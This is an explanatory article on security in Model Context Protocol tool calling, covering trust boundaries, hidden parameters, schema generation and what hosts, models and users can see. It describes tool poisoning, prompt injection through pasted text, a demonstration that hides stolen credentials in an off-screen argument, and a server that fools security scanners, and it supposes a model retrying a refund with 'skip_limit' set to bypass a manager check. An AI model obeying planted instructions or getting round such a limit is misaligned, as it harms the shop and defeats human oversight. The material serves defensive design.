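# Trust boundaries and hidden parameters in tool calling by AI agents

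## What happens when an AI agent calls a tool?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model itself only produces text. To look up an order or move money, it has to write a request in a fixed format, and other code has to read and execute it. The functions a model can request this way are its tools, and the exchange is called tool calling or function calling.

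The model normally sees only the name, short description and list of arguments that the tool's publisher provides, not the code behind the tool. This information is incomplete even when the publisher is honest and careful, because the code may also depend on a login, a configuration file or an undocumented argument. Many of the security problems in tool calling arise from differences between what the publisher describes and what the code does.

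Suppose an online shop's support staff use a chat assistant. A customer writes that a mug arrived broken. A support worker types "refund the mug on order A-1842" into the assistant, and a few seconds later €18.50 is on its way back to the customer's card. Turning that request into a refund involves a model, several programs and probably more than one company.

### From function calling to a shared protocol

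Model vendors began to offer function calling in 2023, with OpenAI doing so in June. A developer sent descriptions of some functions along with the prompt, the model returned a function's name and arguments, and the developer's program ran the function. The same person usually wrote both the description and the code, so there was little reason to distrust either. But developers had to repeat work because formats differed between vendors and every application needed its own connection to every service.

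In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for messages between AI applications and the programs that offer tools. In December 2025, it transferred the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, MCP replaces a custom integration for every tool with one shared contract. MCP also separated the people who write tools from the people who build applications. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 18,000 servers on a single marketplace after about a year. Most users of those servers will never have met the people who wrote them.

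The current revision of the protocol is named for its date, 2026-07-28. It is the fifth, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). In the Model Context Protocol release post (2026), the maintainers report nearly half a billion monthly downloads of their main programming libraries. Automated builds presumably account for much of that, so the number is a rough guide to how many people use the protocol.

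The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)*, recalls that MCP lost ground once agents with terminal access could do most of the same things more flexibly. He has since come back to it, partly because MCP tools are easier to audit and control than a shell with internet access. That advantage is limited by how much the auditor can see of what a tool takes in and does.

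### The parties to a call

The user is the support worker. The host is the application she uses, in this case the chat assistant. It runs the model, or sends text to a vendor that does, and controls what the model receives. The host contains a separate client for each server, and the client exchanges protocol messages with that server. In the architecture guide of the Model Context Protocol (2026), for example, the code editor Visual Studio Code is the host, and it creates one client for a server from the error-tracking company Sentry and another for a server that reads local files.

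The server is the program that offers tools and runs them. The shop's payments team has written one, with a tool named `refund_order`. The server relies on an upstream service, here the payment processor that moves the money, which need not support MCP. AI Engineer's *model context protocol* points out that these are logical roles and do not require separate machines, so a server can be a process on the user's own laptop or a remote service.

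The word "client" causes some confusion in research papers. The "seven major MCP clients" that Huang and colleagues test are whole applications, such as Claude Desktop and Cline, which are hosts in the protocol's terminology.

By design, the parties do not all have the same information. According to the Model Context Protocol's architecture page, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and the full history stays with the host. This is good for the user's privacy, but the payments server, which receives an order number and an amount, cannot tell from those whether anybody asked for a refund.

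### One refund, message by message

The client first sends the server a `tools/list` request. The reply holds one tool definition for each tool, and the entry for the refund tool might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "refund_order",
  "description": "Refund all or part of a paid order to the original payment method.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {
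        "type": "string",
        "description": "Order number, e.g. A-1842"
      },
      "amount_cents": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1 },
      "reason": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount_cents"]
  }
}
```

The input schema, under `inputSchema`, is written in JSON Schema, a standard way to describe the shape of data in JSON, the text format of names and values that all these messages use. `properties` lists the arguments and their types, `required` names the ones a caller must include, and keywords such as `minimum` limit the permitted values. A validator is code that checks a call's arguments against the schema and accepts or rejects them. It rejects a call that omits `amount_cents` or gives the amount as the text "18.50". It accepts a refund of €1,850 on an €18.50 mug, because the schema does not include the mug's price. It also accepts arguments that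 the schema does not mention, because this schema does not set `additionalProperties` to `false`. Software libraries usually generate schemas from the function's code.

The host then gathers the definitions from all its servers into one registry and puts them into the model's context, the text the model uses to write its next output. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has no rules for this step. According to its guide, MCP covers only the exchange of context, and the application's developers decide how to use the model. A host can pass on the definitions whole, shorten them or leave some out. It may also use a stored copy, since the server's reply includes a hint about how long the list stays fresh (five minutes in the guide's example).

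With the support worker's sentence and the definitions in its context, the model writes a tool name and a set of arguments. Tools have been "model-controlled" since the first revision, Model Context Protocol (2024), which means that the model can pick and invoke them on its own reading of the conversation. The host intercepts the output, may ask the user to approve it, and passes it to the right client, which sends a `tools/call` request:

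```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "refund_order",
    "arguments": {
      "order_id": "A-1842",
      "amount_cents": 1850,
      "reason": "Mug arrived broken"
    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "support-desk",
        "version": "1.0.0"
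      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {
        "elicitation": {}
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The model chose the name and the arguments. The client wrote everything else, including the `_meta` block, which tells the server which revision the client uses and what it can handle. Earlier revisions settled these matters once, at the start of a session; the current one has no sessions, so every request has to carry them. The protocol version and the client's capabilities are compulsory, and under the base-protocol page, Model Context Protocol's *Overview*, a server must reject a request that lacks either. (The sample call in the Model Context Protocol release post lacks both, so a strict server would turn it away. A fuller sample from the Agentic AI Foundation has them.)

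The server checks the arguments and runs its function, which contacts the payment processor. The server then returns a result, such as "Refunded €18.50 on order A-1842". The client passes this to the host, which adds it to the context, and the model writes a reply for the support worker.

Two other outcomes are common. If the order number does not exist, the server returns a result with an error flag, and the host should pass it to the model so that the model can correct the call and retry. If the server first needs information or confirmation from the user, such as confirmation of a large refund, it can return an interim result that contains a request for it, called an elicitation. The client then repeats the call with the user's answer attached.

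### Where trust boundaries lie

A trust boundary is a point where data or instructions pass between parties that should not rely on each other unchecked, and the refund crosses several. The term comes from computer security. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency's guidance for organisations that adopt the protocol, recommends drawing such boundaries between agents, plugins, models and end users, and treating each as a zone with its own assumptions and controls.

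The tool definition crosses a trust boundary when it arrives from the server. A dishonest operator can misdescribe the tool or put instructions to the model in the description, an attack known as tool poisoning. An honest operator may have changed the code and forgotten to update the description. Huang and colleagues found that five of the seven applications they tested did not validate definitions before use. The Model Context Protocol specification, *Tools* (2026), requires clients to treat optional hints about a tool's behaviour, such as whether it only reads data, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Someone must still decide which servers to trust.

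The next step, from the model to the host, can also go wrong. The model can pick the wrong order or invent a value, which can do damage even without an attack. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) describes a model that gets a tool's parameters wrong and so sends sensitive data to a public log. The model can also follow instructions that reached its context from elsewhere, such as from a customer's email that the support worker pasted in.

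User approval is meant to catch such errors, but it is also a trust boundary. The user relies on the host to display the call accurately, and a user who approves forty calls a day may stop reading them. A dishonest user could also approve a refund for a friend. On the overview page of the Model Context Protocol specification, hosts "must" obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool, but this is not a formal requirement, because the "must" is in lower case and the page gives such keywords their formal sense only in capitals. The tools page has a formal recommendation, a capitalised SHOULD, for a human who can deny calls. The maintainers acknowledge that the protocol itself cannot enforce any of this.

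A server should not trust incoming requests, because anyone who can reach it can write a `tools/call` message by hand, with no model or host involved. The specification therefore requires servers to validate all inputs and control access. The `clientInfo` field does not reliably identify the sender, because senders fill it in themselves and the protocol does not verify it.

The payment processor then receives a refund request for €18.50 with the shop's valid key. It has to trust the server that the refund is legitimate. If someone without the right to issue refunds has led the server to make that request, the server has become a confused deputy, the security term for a program that uses its authority for someone who lacks it.

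The result returns along the same path and enters the model's context, close to the user's own words. It can contain text from outsiders, such as a note that the customer attached to the order. The NSA guidance says to treat each output as untrusted input to the next stage, even when it comes from a component that someone has already vetted.

### Four kinds of hidden parameter

A hidden parameter is any input that affects a tool call and that the model, the client or the user cannot see. The term covers four different kinds of input, and the refund tool can have all four.

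An injected parameter is one that the function needs but the input schema omits, because the server or the agent framework fills it in at run time. Suppose the refund function also takes a `staff_id`, which the server derives from the support worker's login. The schema has no field for `staff_id`, so if the server ignores any value the model sends anyway, the model cannot issue a refund under another person's ID.

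The caller supplies the value of an undeclared argument. Suppose a programmer on the payments team added a `skip_limit_check` option for testing and never removed it. The published schema does not list the option, so the model would not normally use it, but the code still accepts it. The schema above allows extra properties, so a call that sets `skip_limit_check` to true would pass validation, and an attacker would only need to know the option's name to use it.

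Out-of-band input reaches the server outside the arguments. Examples include the `_meta` block and an HTTP header with the user's access token. The server may also read the payment processor's key from an environment variable, a setting that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. An injected value can be derived from out-of-band input. For example, the server uses the access token to work out who is logged in, then passes the result to the function as the injected `staff_id`.

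The last kind of hidden parameter appears in the schema, and the model fills it in like any other argument, but the user does not see it when approving the call. The `reason` field could be used this way. Huang and colleagues observed that Claude Desktop and Cline display every parameter in their approval dialogs, but that long values run off to the side and the user has to scroll to read them. In their demonstration, an argument named `sidenote` contained stolen credentials beyond the visible edge of the dialog, so the user could approve the call without seeing them.

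## How does program code become a tool description?

A developer usually writes an ordinary function and lets a library produce the tool definition. According to the package page of the *MCP Python SDK*, the Model Context Protocol's official software development kit for Python, its sample server contains no JSON Schema, request parsing or validation code. The library generates all of these from the function's name, parameters and opening comment, without examining the code in the function's body.

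Suppose the payments team's first draft of the refund tool, before it settled on the `refund_order` definition shown earlier, was this function:

```python
@mcp.tool()
async def issue_refund(
    order_id: str,
    amount_cents: int,
    customer_id: str,
    ctx: Context,
    skip_limit: bool = False,
) -> str:
    """Refund all or part of a paid order.

    Args:
        order_id: Order number, e.g. A-1842.
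        amount_cents: Amount in euro cents.

    Raises:
        ValueError: If the amount exceeds what the customer paid.
    """
    order = await orders.get(order_id)
    if amount_cents > order.paid_cents:
        raise ValueError("Refund exceeds the amount paid")
    if amount_cents > 10_000 and not skip_limit:
        raise ValueError("Refunds over €100 need a manager")
    await processor.refund(order.payment_id, amount_cents)
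    await mailer.send_receipt(customer_id, amount_cents)
    audit_log.write(ctx.request_id, order_id)
    return f"Refunded {amount_cents} cents on order {order_id}"
```

Here `orders`, `processor`, `mailer` and `audit_log` stand for the team's own code.

### From function to schema

The line `@mcp.tool()` is a decorator, Python's notation for passing a function to other code as soon as the program defines it. The official MCP Python SDK, whose source code is public, eventually passes the function to a routine named `Tool.from_function`.

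The routine first takes the function's name, `issue_refund`, as the tool's name. It then copies the whole docstring (the text in triple quotes) into the tool's description, including the lists of arguments and errors. If the function has no docstring, the description is empty and the server still starts. The developer can override the name and description in the decorator.

Next, the routine looks for a parameter of type `Context`. The library creates this object for each request, and the function can use it to read the request's ID and HTTP headers or to ask the user a question. The MCP Python SDK's *The Context* explains that the library finds the parameter by its type annotation, not by its name. If a programmer wrote `ctx` without the annotation, it would therefore become an ordinary argument that the model could fill in.

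The library then builds a validation model from the remaining parameters. It does this with Pydantic, a widely used Python package for checking data. The validation model is a class with one field per parameter, and each field holds a type and, where there is one, a default value. Pydantic turns the class into JSON Schema: `str` becomes `string`, `int` becomes `integer`, and every parameter without a default goes into the `required` list. For `issue_refund` the result looks like this, apart from some `title` labels that certain versions add:

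```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id": { "type": "string" },
    "amount_cents": { "type": "integer" },
    "customer_id": { "type": "string" },
    "skip_limit": { "type": "boolean", "default": false }
  },
  "required": ["order_id", "amount_cents", "customer_id"]
}
```

The schema lists four of the function's five parameters. It omits `ctx` because the server supplies that value and the model should not.

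When a call arrives, the library also uses the validation model to check the arguments, according to the source in the MCP Python SDK's *func_metadata*. It then adds the context object and runs the function. Some hosts make the common mistake of sending a list or an object as JSON text, so before the check the library tries to parse such text into the structure the function expects. A comment in the code names Claude Desktop as an application that seems unable to send them any other way.

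### Arguments that nobody meant to offer

`customer_id` and `skip_limit` are in the schema only because they are in the function's signature. The library publishes every parameter unless the developer has marked it for the server to fill.

In a tool call, the model supplies `customer_id`, though a programmer used to web applications might expect the calling program to supply it from a logged-in session. Because the argument is required, the model has to find an ID in the conversation, ask the support worker or make one up. The schema accepts any text, and the function never compares `customer_id` with the order, so a wrong value would send the receipt to another customer. The simplest repair is to delete the parameter and read the customer from the order record.

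`skip_limit` is more dangerous. The forgotten `skip_limit_check` option in the earlier example was absent from the schema, so the model had no reason to use it. Here the library has included the option in the schema, and its name makes its purpose clear. Suppose the model requests a refund of €120 and the function raises "Refunds over €100 need a manager". The library returns that message to the model so that it can correct the call, which the Model Context Protocol tutorial for the Python library presents as a benefit. The model could then get the refund through by repeating the call with `skip_limit` set to true. A careful model might request a manager instead, but the definition contains no instruction to do so.

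The team can remove the parameter from the signature or have the server fill it. In FastMCP, a separate Python library for MCP servers, developers mark parameters for the server to fill with `Depends()`. In version 2 of the official library, they use `Resolve`.

### What the schema leaves out

None of the code below the docstring affects the schema. For example, the comparison with the amount paid would stop the €1,850 refund on an €18.50 mug, but the input schema doesn't include this rule because the limit is in a database and differs for every order. A model can learn of the rule only from the docstring or from a failed call.

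The description also omits side effects. The function moves money through an outside company, sends an email and writes to a log, but the description given to the model, the host and the user mentions only the refund. The schema doesn't show which key the server uses at the payment processor, what else that key permits, or who may issue refunds. The function above doesn't check who is asking, and its schema would look the same if it did.

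Some omissions concern faults in the code. The function compares the refund with the amount the customer originally paid and ignores earlier refunds, so two identical calls could return €18.50 twice unless the payment processor refuses the second. A repeat call can happen even if the model makes no mistake. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, the 2026-07-28 revision removed the mechanism for resuming a broken response over HTTP, and a client whose connection fails must send the request again under a new ID. If the connection breaks after the money has moved but before the answer arrives, the server receives what looks like a new refund request.

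A tool definition can include a warning about this. Developers can use optional hints, which the specification calls annotations, to state whether a tool only reads data, whether it may destroy something, whether a repeated call has any further effect, and whether it reaches beyond a closed set of data. Developers set these hints by hand in the decorator, since the library does not infer them from the code, and the Model Context Protocol tutorial warns developers never to rely on a client to act on them.

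Developers can move some checks into the function signature. If they declare `amount_cents` as `Annotated[int, Field(ge=1, le=10000)]`, the schema gains a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 10,000, and the library rejects any amount outside those bounds before the function runs. The draft needs the minimum because a refund of minus 500 cents currently passes both of its checks and goes on to the payment processor. The `Literal` type similarly restricts a parameter to a fixed list of values. Rules that depend on the order, the user or the time of day have to stay in the code, because limits in the signature are the same for every call.

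### One function, two definitions

The same function can produce different definitions in different libraries. The official MCP Python SDK had a class called `FastMCP`, which was renamed `MCPServer` in version 2, so "FastMCP" in an older tutorial can mean either that class or the separate FastMCP library.

The two libraries treat docstrings differently. Since version 3.2.4, FastMCP has split a docstring into its parts. The free text at the top becomes the tool's description, each entry under `Args` becomes the description of that argument, and FastMCP drops sections such as `Returns`, `Raises` and `Example`. For `issue_refund` the difference is considerable:

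| Part of the definition | MCP Python SDK | FastMCP |
|---|---|---|
| Tool description | The whole docstring | "Refund all or part of a paid order." |
| Description of `order_id` | None | "Order number, e.g. A-1842." |
| Warning that the amount must not exceed the payment | Inside the tool description | Absent |
| Display title | None unless the developer sets one | "Issue Refund" |

FastMCP gives the model tidier information on each argument but omits the one sentence about the rule on amounts. The official library includes that sentence along with everything else in the docstring, so a note written for colleagues about an internal system or an unfixed bug would go to every client that lists the tools. According to the documentation of a third library, mcp-use, developers should explicitly attach a description to each parameter, because the meaning of the arguments will otherwise be unclear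 to a model. Explicit descriptions are also a good idea with the official library, and they still work after a move to FastMCP, which gives them priority over the docstring.

The libraries also differ in how they publish shared types. If several arguments use the same structure, JSON Schema lets an author define it once under `$defs` and refer to it with `$ref`. The official library publishes these references, but FastMCP normally replaces each one with a full copy of the definition because some hosts, including Claude Desktop and VS Code Copilot, do not fully support references.

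The server's check can also differ from the published schema. The schema above requires an integer for `amount_cents`, but FastMCP by default also accepts the text "1850" and converts it, since models often send numbers that way. Developers can turn on a strict mode that enforces the exact schema. The libraries' behavior is reversed for objects sent as text, which the official library tries to parse and FastMCP rejects.

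Upgrading a library can change a tool's definition even when nobody has edited the function. In the official tutorial's schemas, every property has a `title`, such as "Query" for `query`, which the tutorial describes as a leftover from Pydantic. The library's newer source omits the titles that Pydantic derives from field names. The change is harmless, but a host that compares definitions over time would register it as an edit to every tool.

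### Other routes to a definition

The Python method depends on type hints that remain available while the program runs. TypeScript's compiler removes type annotations when it translates a program into JavaScript, so a running server cannot read them. Developers therefore write a validation schema as an object, often with the Zod library, and pass it to the server alongside the function. For instance, in the sample code for a change to the Model Context Protocol, `z.number()` declares that a tool returns a bare number. TypeScript can derive the function's argument types from the schema, so the compiler reports an error if the function reads an argument that the schema lacks.

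Plain JavaScript has no compiler to generate a tool description from the code. In mctx, a small JavaScript library for the Model Context Protocol, the developer attaches the list of arguments to the function as a separate property. The language does not connect that list to the fields the function reads, so a later edit can change one without the other.

Many tools are wrappers around an existing web service, which often has an OpenAPI file, a machine-readable list of its operations and their parameters. A generator can turn each operation into a tool, using the operation's summary as the description and its parameters as the input schema. This is quick even for a service with two hundred operations, but it can expose parameters to the model that the service's designers meant for other programs. The file may also be out of date, which would make the generated tools inaccurate.

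Translation can also introduce errors. OpenAPI 3.0 used its own variant of JSON Schema, in which `nullable: true` marks a value that may be null. Standard JSON Schema has no `nullable` keyword and validators ignore it, so a generator that copies it unchanged produces a tool that rejects null values. OpenAPI 3.1 adopted standard JSON Schema, which removed this problem for files written in that version.

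Finally, a developer can write the definition by hand. According to a documentation site hosted by Mintlify, a decorator for in-process Claude tools takes the name, description and input schema as explicit arguments. The payments team could write a schema that lists three arguments and omits the rest, but the schema would not update automatically when the code changed.

Hand-written schemas need care even when a tool has no arguments. The Model Context Protocol specification permits `{"type": "object"}` for such a tool, but this schema accepts any object. The specification recommends adding `"additionalProperties": false` so that only an empty object passes.

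### What the 2026-07-28 revision changed

Before the current revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an input schema could contain only `type`, `properties` and `required` at its top level, according to SEP-2106, the proposal to loosen this rule. A schema could list arguments and mark some as required, but it could not make one argument depend on another. The current revision, 2026-07-28, allows every keyword in JSON Schema 2020-12, the version MCP assumes when a schema does not name one. The arguments must still form an object.

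The payments team could now publish its €100 limit as a condition and replace `skip_limit` with a reference to a manager's approval:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id": { "type": "string" },
    "amount_cents": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1 },
    "approval_id": { "type": "string" }
  },
  "required": ["order_id", "amount_cents"],
  "if": {
    "properties": {
      "amount_cents": { "exclusiveMinimum": 10000 }
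    },
    "required": ["amount_cents"]
  },
  "then": { "required": ["approval_id"] }
}
```

A validator now rejects a refund of 12,000 cents that has no `approval_id`. It cannot check whether the approval is genuine, so the server still has to look up the approval. Python type hints have no equivalent of `if` and `then`, so a developer has to add the condition by hand. The limit is then in both the code and the schema, and anyone who raises it to €150 in the code has to remember to update the schema too.

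Other new keywords combine whole schemas. With `oneOf`, for example, a tool can accept either an order number or a customer's name and refuse a call that supplies both. The keyword `additionalProperties` can forbid extra arguments, but it allows only the properties listed beside it, so next to a `oneOf` it would reject arguments that one of the alternatives allows. The newer `unevaluatedProperties` takes the alternatives into account.

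*Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12* (Caldeira, 2026) describes a small demonstration with two versions of a bank-transfer tool that requires a compliance code for transfers above $10,000. One version states this rule only in its descriptions, and the other has it in the schema as an `if` and `then`. Caldeira sent both versions a transfer of $12,500 and withheld the code from the first call. Neither version recorded the transfer on that call. The version with the rule only in its descriptions returned "transfer rejected", and the agent stopped. The version with the rule in its schema returned the name of the missing field, and the agent copied the code from the user's prompt, tried again and succeeded.

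The demonstration shows how a precise schema can help an agent recover, but it is a single scripted case and doesn't measure how often agents make the mistake. The plain version also differs in two ways, since it has a less precise schema and hides the reason for its refusal. An error message such as "compliance code missing" might have helped that agent recover without any change to the schema. Caldeira points out that the demonstration prints the valid code in the schema, where any client can read it, and that a real bank would have to verify approvals on the server.

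Richer schemas brought new risks because the host has to process a document that a stranger may have written. A `$ref` can hold a web address as well as a pointer within the same document. If the host fetched these addresses automatically, a hostile server could use a tool definition to make the host send requests to machines inside the company's network, an attack known as server-side request forgery. The Model Context Protocol specification therefore forbids automatic fetching of network references. Developers may offer it as an option that is off by default, but they should then restrict the permitted hosts, limit time and size, and log each address. If validation fails because a reference is unresolved, the software should reject the schema. Treating the missing part as if it allowed anything would let an attacker disable a check by pointing it at a dead link.

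A schema can also exhaust the validator's resources. If a schema has 20 definitions and each refers twice to the next, the file is short, but a simple validator may have to check the last definition 2¹⁹ times, or about half a million. The specification recommends reasonable limits, such as a maximum depth, number of subschemas or validation time, but gives no figures. Unlike the ban on fetching, these limits are not strict requirements.

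SEP-2106 warns that older clients may fail to validate an input schema that contains the new keywords. A server can also send tool results as plain text, but input schemas have no such fallback. Developers who support both older and newer clients therefore have to keep the schema's conditions simple or accept that some clients cannot use the tool.

### How often schemas go wrong

The best available count of schema faults comes from Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*. They found 13,555 GitHub projects that use the official Python library and kept 279 after removing unpopular projects, tutorials and other unsuitable cases. Those 279 had 8,304 closed issues in English. A language model picked out the bug reports, and 3,282 remained after further clean-up. The researchers sorted these into 101 clusters by topic, selected the clusters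 about MCP, and added reports from elsewhere whose summaries mentioned it. They read the resulting 407 reports themselves, set aside 24 whose cause or authenticity they could not establish, and gave the rest 419 labels, since a report can describe more than one fault.

Four of their categories concern schemas or the interface that a schema describes:

| Fault | Labels |
|---|---|
| Inputs do not match the declared parameter schema or types | 14 |
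| Outdated or mismatched function signatures and argument parsing | 7 |
| Incorrect registration of a tool, including its name, schema or timing | 16 |
| Response does not match the expected structure or format | 7 |

Together they make up 44 of the 419 labels, or about 10 per cent. That is an upper estimate, because some registration faults do not involve schemas. The 14 labels in the first row include cases where a library generated an incomplete or incorrect schema. Taraghi and colleagues assigned 49 labels to missing or incompatible software packages on the server alone, so schema faults are a recurring problem in these projects, but not the main one.

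A single faulty schema can disable every tool on a server, though. SEP-2106 cites a FastMCP bug in which this happened because a schema used `$ref` without declaring an object type.

The figures are uncertain because the model that picked out the bug reports scored 0.77 out of 1 on F1, a standard accuracy measure, in a test on only 40 issues. The table may also be missing a few bugs from a separate cluster of 66 about data types and schemas, which fell outside the MCP group. The study covers only Python, and its developer survey took place when MCP was less than a year old, well before the new keywords arrived.

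The study also does not reliably show how many tools expose an argument like `skip_limit`. It counts faults that somebody noticed and reported, usually because something failed. A refund that goes through with the limit switched off produces no error message and appears in the logs as a successful call.

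## What can the model, the client and the user each see?

Before the first call, a client's only information about a tool is its definition. The host passes part of the definition to the model and shows part, possibly a different one, to the user. It can't give either of them anything the server hasn't published, such as the fact that the refund function compares the refund with the amount paid.

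The client column also covers the rest of the host, which can read whatever its client sends or receives. A network intermediary is a proxy, gateway or load balancer between client and server. The last column applies only when the server is remote and the intermediary decrypts the traffic. "In the body" means the intermediary has to parse the message body to find the item.

| Input or output | Model | Client | User | Server | Network intermediary |
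|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function body | No | No | Only if the source is public or on her machine | Yes | No |
| Injected parameters | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Tool and parameter descriptions | If the host passes them on | Yes | If the host displays them | Yes | In the body |
| Defaults | If the schema lists them and the host passes them on | If the schema lists them | If the host displays them | Yes | In the body, if the schema lists them |
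| Behaviour hints (annotations) | If the host passes them on | Yes | If the host displays them | Yes | In the body |
| Request metadata (`_meta`) | Not normally | Yes | Not normally | Yes | In the body |
| HTTP headers | No, though it writes some of the values | Yes | Not normally | Yes | Yes |
| Environment variables | Not normally | If the host starts the server | If she set them | Yes | No |
| Text results | In most hosts | Yes | If the host displays them | Yes | In the body |
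| Structured results | In some hosts | Yes | If the host displays them | Yes | In the body |

### Inputs that stay on the server

A user can read the function body if the source code is published, but with a remote server she can't confirm that the operator is running that version. Injected parameters are hidden even from the client. The client sends the support worker's access token but never receives the `staff_id` that the server derives from it, unless the server includes that ID in the result. Without it, nobody on the host's side will notice if the server attributes the refund to the wrong employee.

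Who can see an environment variable depends on where the server runs. A host can start a server as a process on the user's machine and exchange messages with it over standard input and output, a transport called stdio. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, such a server should take its credentials from the environment. The host usually supplies those variables from a configuration file that the user filled in, so the host and the user both have access to the processor's key. If the server is remote, only its operator has access to the key. The model doesn't receive the variables in either case, but an agent that can read local files might find them in the configuration file.

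Only some defaults are visible in the schema, because the library normally copies those in the function's signature but not those set in the function's body. A default in the schema is only descriptive, since a JSON Schema validator doesn't fill in missing values. The function fills them in, and after a careless edit it can use a different value from the one in the schema.

A default can also hide an effect from the user. Suppose the refund tool had an optional `notify_customer` argument that defaults to true. If the model leaves it out, the call contains only the order number, the amount and the reason. An approval dialog that lists the call's arguments would not show the support worker that the tool will also email the customer.

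### How the host changes a definition

Two users of the same server can be given different tool lists. The Model Context Protocol specification forbids a server to vary its list from one connection to the next, but the list may depend on the authorisation sent with the request. The payments server could list `refund_order` only for staff who may issue refunds, although leaving it off the list doesn't by itself stop other people from calling it. The server's reply has a `cacheScope` field, which controls whether shared intermediaries may store the reply. If the team set this field to "public" on a personalised list, a shared cache could serve one worker's list to another.

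A tool's name can change on the way to the model. When two servers both offer a tool called `search`, the specification recommends that the host tell them apart, for example with a prefix for each server. The model might then write `payments_refund_order`, which the host has to convert back to `refund_order` before the client sends the call. The user may see a third name, because a definition can include a `title` for display. A dishonest server could give its refund tool the title "Look up order", and a user who saw only the title would misunderstand what the model had requested.

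The input schema can also lose some of its contents. A model provider's interface may not accept every keyword that Model Context Protocol allows, so the host may have to remove the unsupported ones or rewrite the schema. If the host drops `if` and `then` from the version of the refund schema that requires an `approval_id` above €100, the model sees `approval_id` as an ordinary optional argument. The server still rejects a €120 refund without it, and the model can recover only if the error message names the missing field. The host could avoid the failed call by restating the condition in the tool's description.

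Some hosts now keep tool definitions out of the model's context until the model needs them, a feature usually called tool search. The coding agent Kiro leaves unused MCP definitions out of each request to save context, according to Kiro's *Tool Search*. Its desktop editor has done this automatically since version 1.3. Anthropic offers the same feature in its coding agent, Claude Code, and in the software kit built on it. With the `auto` setting, the kit counts every definition it could defer towards one combined threshold, including MCP tools from all servers except those marked `alwaysLoad`. Installing an unrelated server with dozens of tools could therefore push the refund tool out of the initial context.

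Claude Code users may not know whether tool search is on. An environment variable on the host can turn it off, an organisation's managed settings can keep it on despite that variable, and sessions configured for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, never use it. A warning in the description of `refund_order` has no effect on the model until the host loads the tool's definition. A vague description could also keep the search from finding the tool.

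A host may shorten a long tool description on screen but give the model the full text, so the model can receive text from the server that the user doesn't see. An attacker can get the same result with invisible characters. The host may not pass behaviour hints to the model, and might use them only to choose an icon or decide whether to ask for approval.

### Metadata on each request

Model Context Protocol reserves several keys besides the three in the refund call's `_meta` block. A client sends `progressToken` to ask for progress reports and `logLevel` to set how detailed the server's log messages should be. The keys `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage` hold tracing data, which operators use to follow one request through several systems. Extensions and companies can add keys under their own prefixes.

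The shop could use such a key to attach the support ticket number, say as `com.example-shop/ticket`, and the payments server could store it with the refund. This is a sensible use of a hidden input, because the host already has the right number and the model might copy it wrongly. But the server can't treat the number as proof that a ticket exists, since anyone able to send requests can put any value in `_meta`.

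The `baggage` key can contain any names and values that an application puts there. If a company's host adds a customer's account number for internal monitoring and then sends the same metadata to an outside server, the number leaves the company. Neither the conversation nor a dialog that lists only the arguments shows this.

The specification also advises servers not to change their behaviour based on the client's self-reported name and version. A hostile server can ignore that advice. It could recognise a security scanner by name, return harmless tool descriptions to it, and send different ones to other clients.

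When a server asks the user a question during a call, the client repeats the call with the answer and can send two more inputs alongside the arguments. The user's answer goes in a field called `inputResponses`, so the model need not see it. The client also sends back a string called `requestState` if the server issued one. The string in the specification's example is Base64-encoded JSON, which anyone can decode to `{"location":"New York"}`. If the payments server stored an approved amount this way, it would need to sign the string or check the amount again, because a client could alter it.

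### Arguments in HTTP headers

HTTP headers are lines of information that precede the body of a web request. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* now requires three of them on every MCP tool call over HTTP. `MCP-Protocol-Version` repeats the revision from `_meta`, `Mcp-Method` repeats the method, and `Mcp-Name` repeats the tool's name. A gateway can use these headers to route, count or block calls to `refund_order` without parsing any JSON.

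A server can have arguments copied into headers as well, by adding `x-mcp-header` to an argument in the input schema. The Agentic AI Foundation considers this the underrated part of the change. Suppose the shop wants its gateway to stop any refund above €100. The payments team would mark the amount like this:

```json
"amount_cents": {
  "type": "integer",
  "minimum": 1,
  "x-mcp-header": "Amount"
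}
```

The client then has to add a matching header, whose name always begins with `Mcp-Param-`. Apart from some routine lines, the headers of the refund call become:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer ACCESS_TOKEN
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: refund_order
Mcp-Param-Amount: 1850
```

The amount now appears twice in the request, and an attacker could send two different values. The header might contain 1850, which the gateway accepts, while the body contains 185000, which the server would use for the refund. The specification therefore requires any server that processes the body to compare the two values. If they differ, or if a required header is missing, the server must reject the request with HTTP status 400 and error code -32020 (`HeaderMismatch`).

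An honest client can trigger the same error. If the team adds the `x-mcp-header` line while a host still has an older copy of the definition, the client sends no `Mcp-Param-Amount` header and the server rejects the call. The client should then fetch the tool list again and retry with the header. The error may never reach the model, because hosts don't have to pass on protocol errors.

The gateway must also check the protocol version. Earlier revisions did not require the server to compare the headers with the body, so an attacker could declare an older version to try to make the server skip the comparison. The specification recommends that a gateway which enforces rules on these headers reject requests with an older version or none. Even then, the comparison proves only that header and body agree, not that the support worker approved €18.50.

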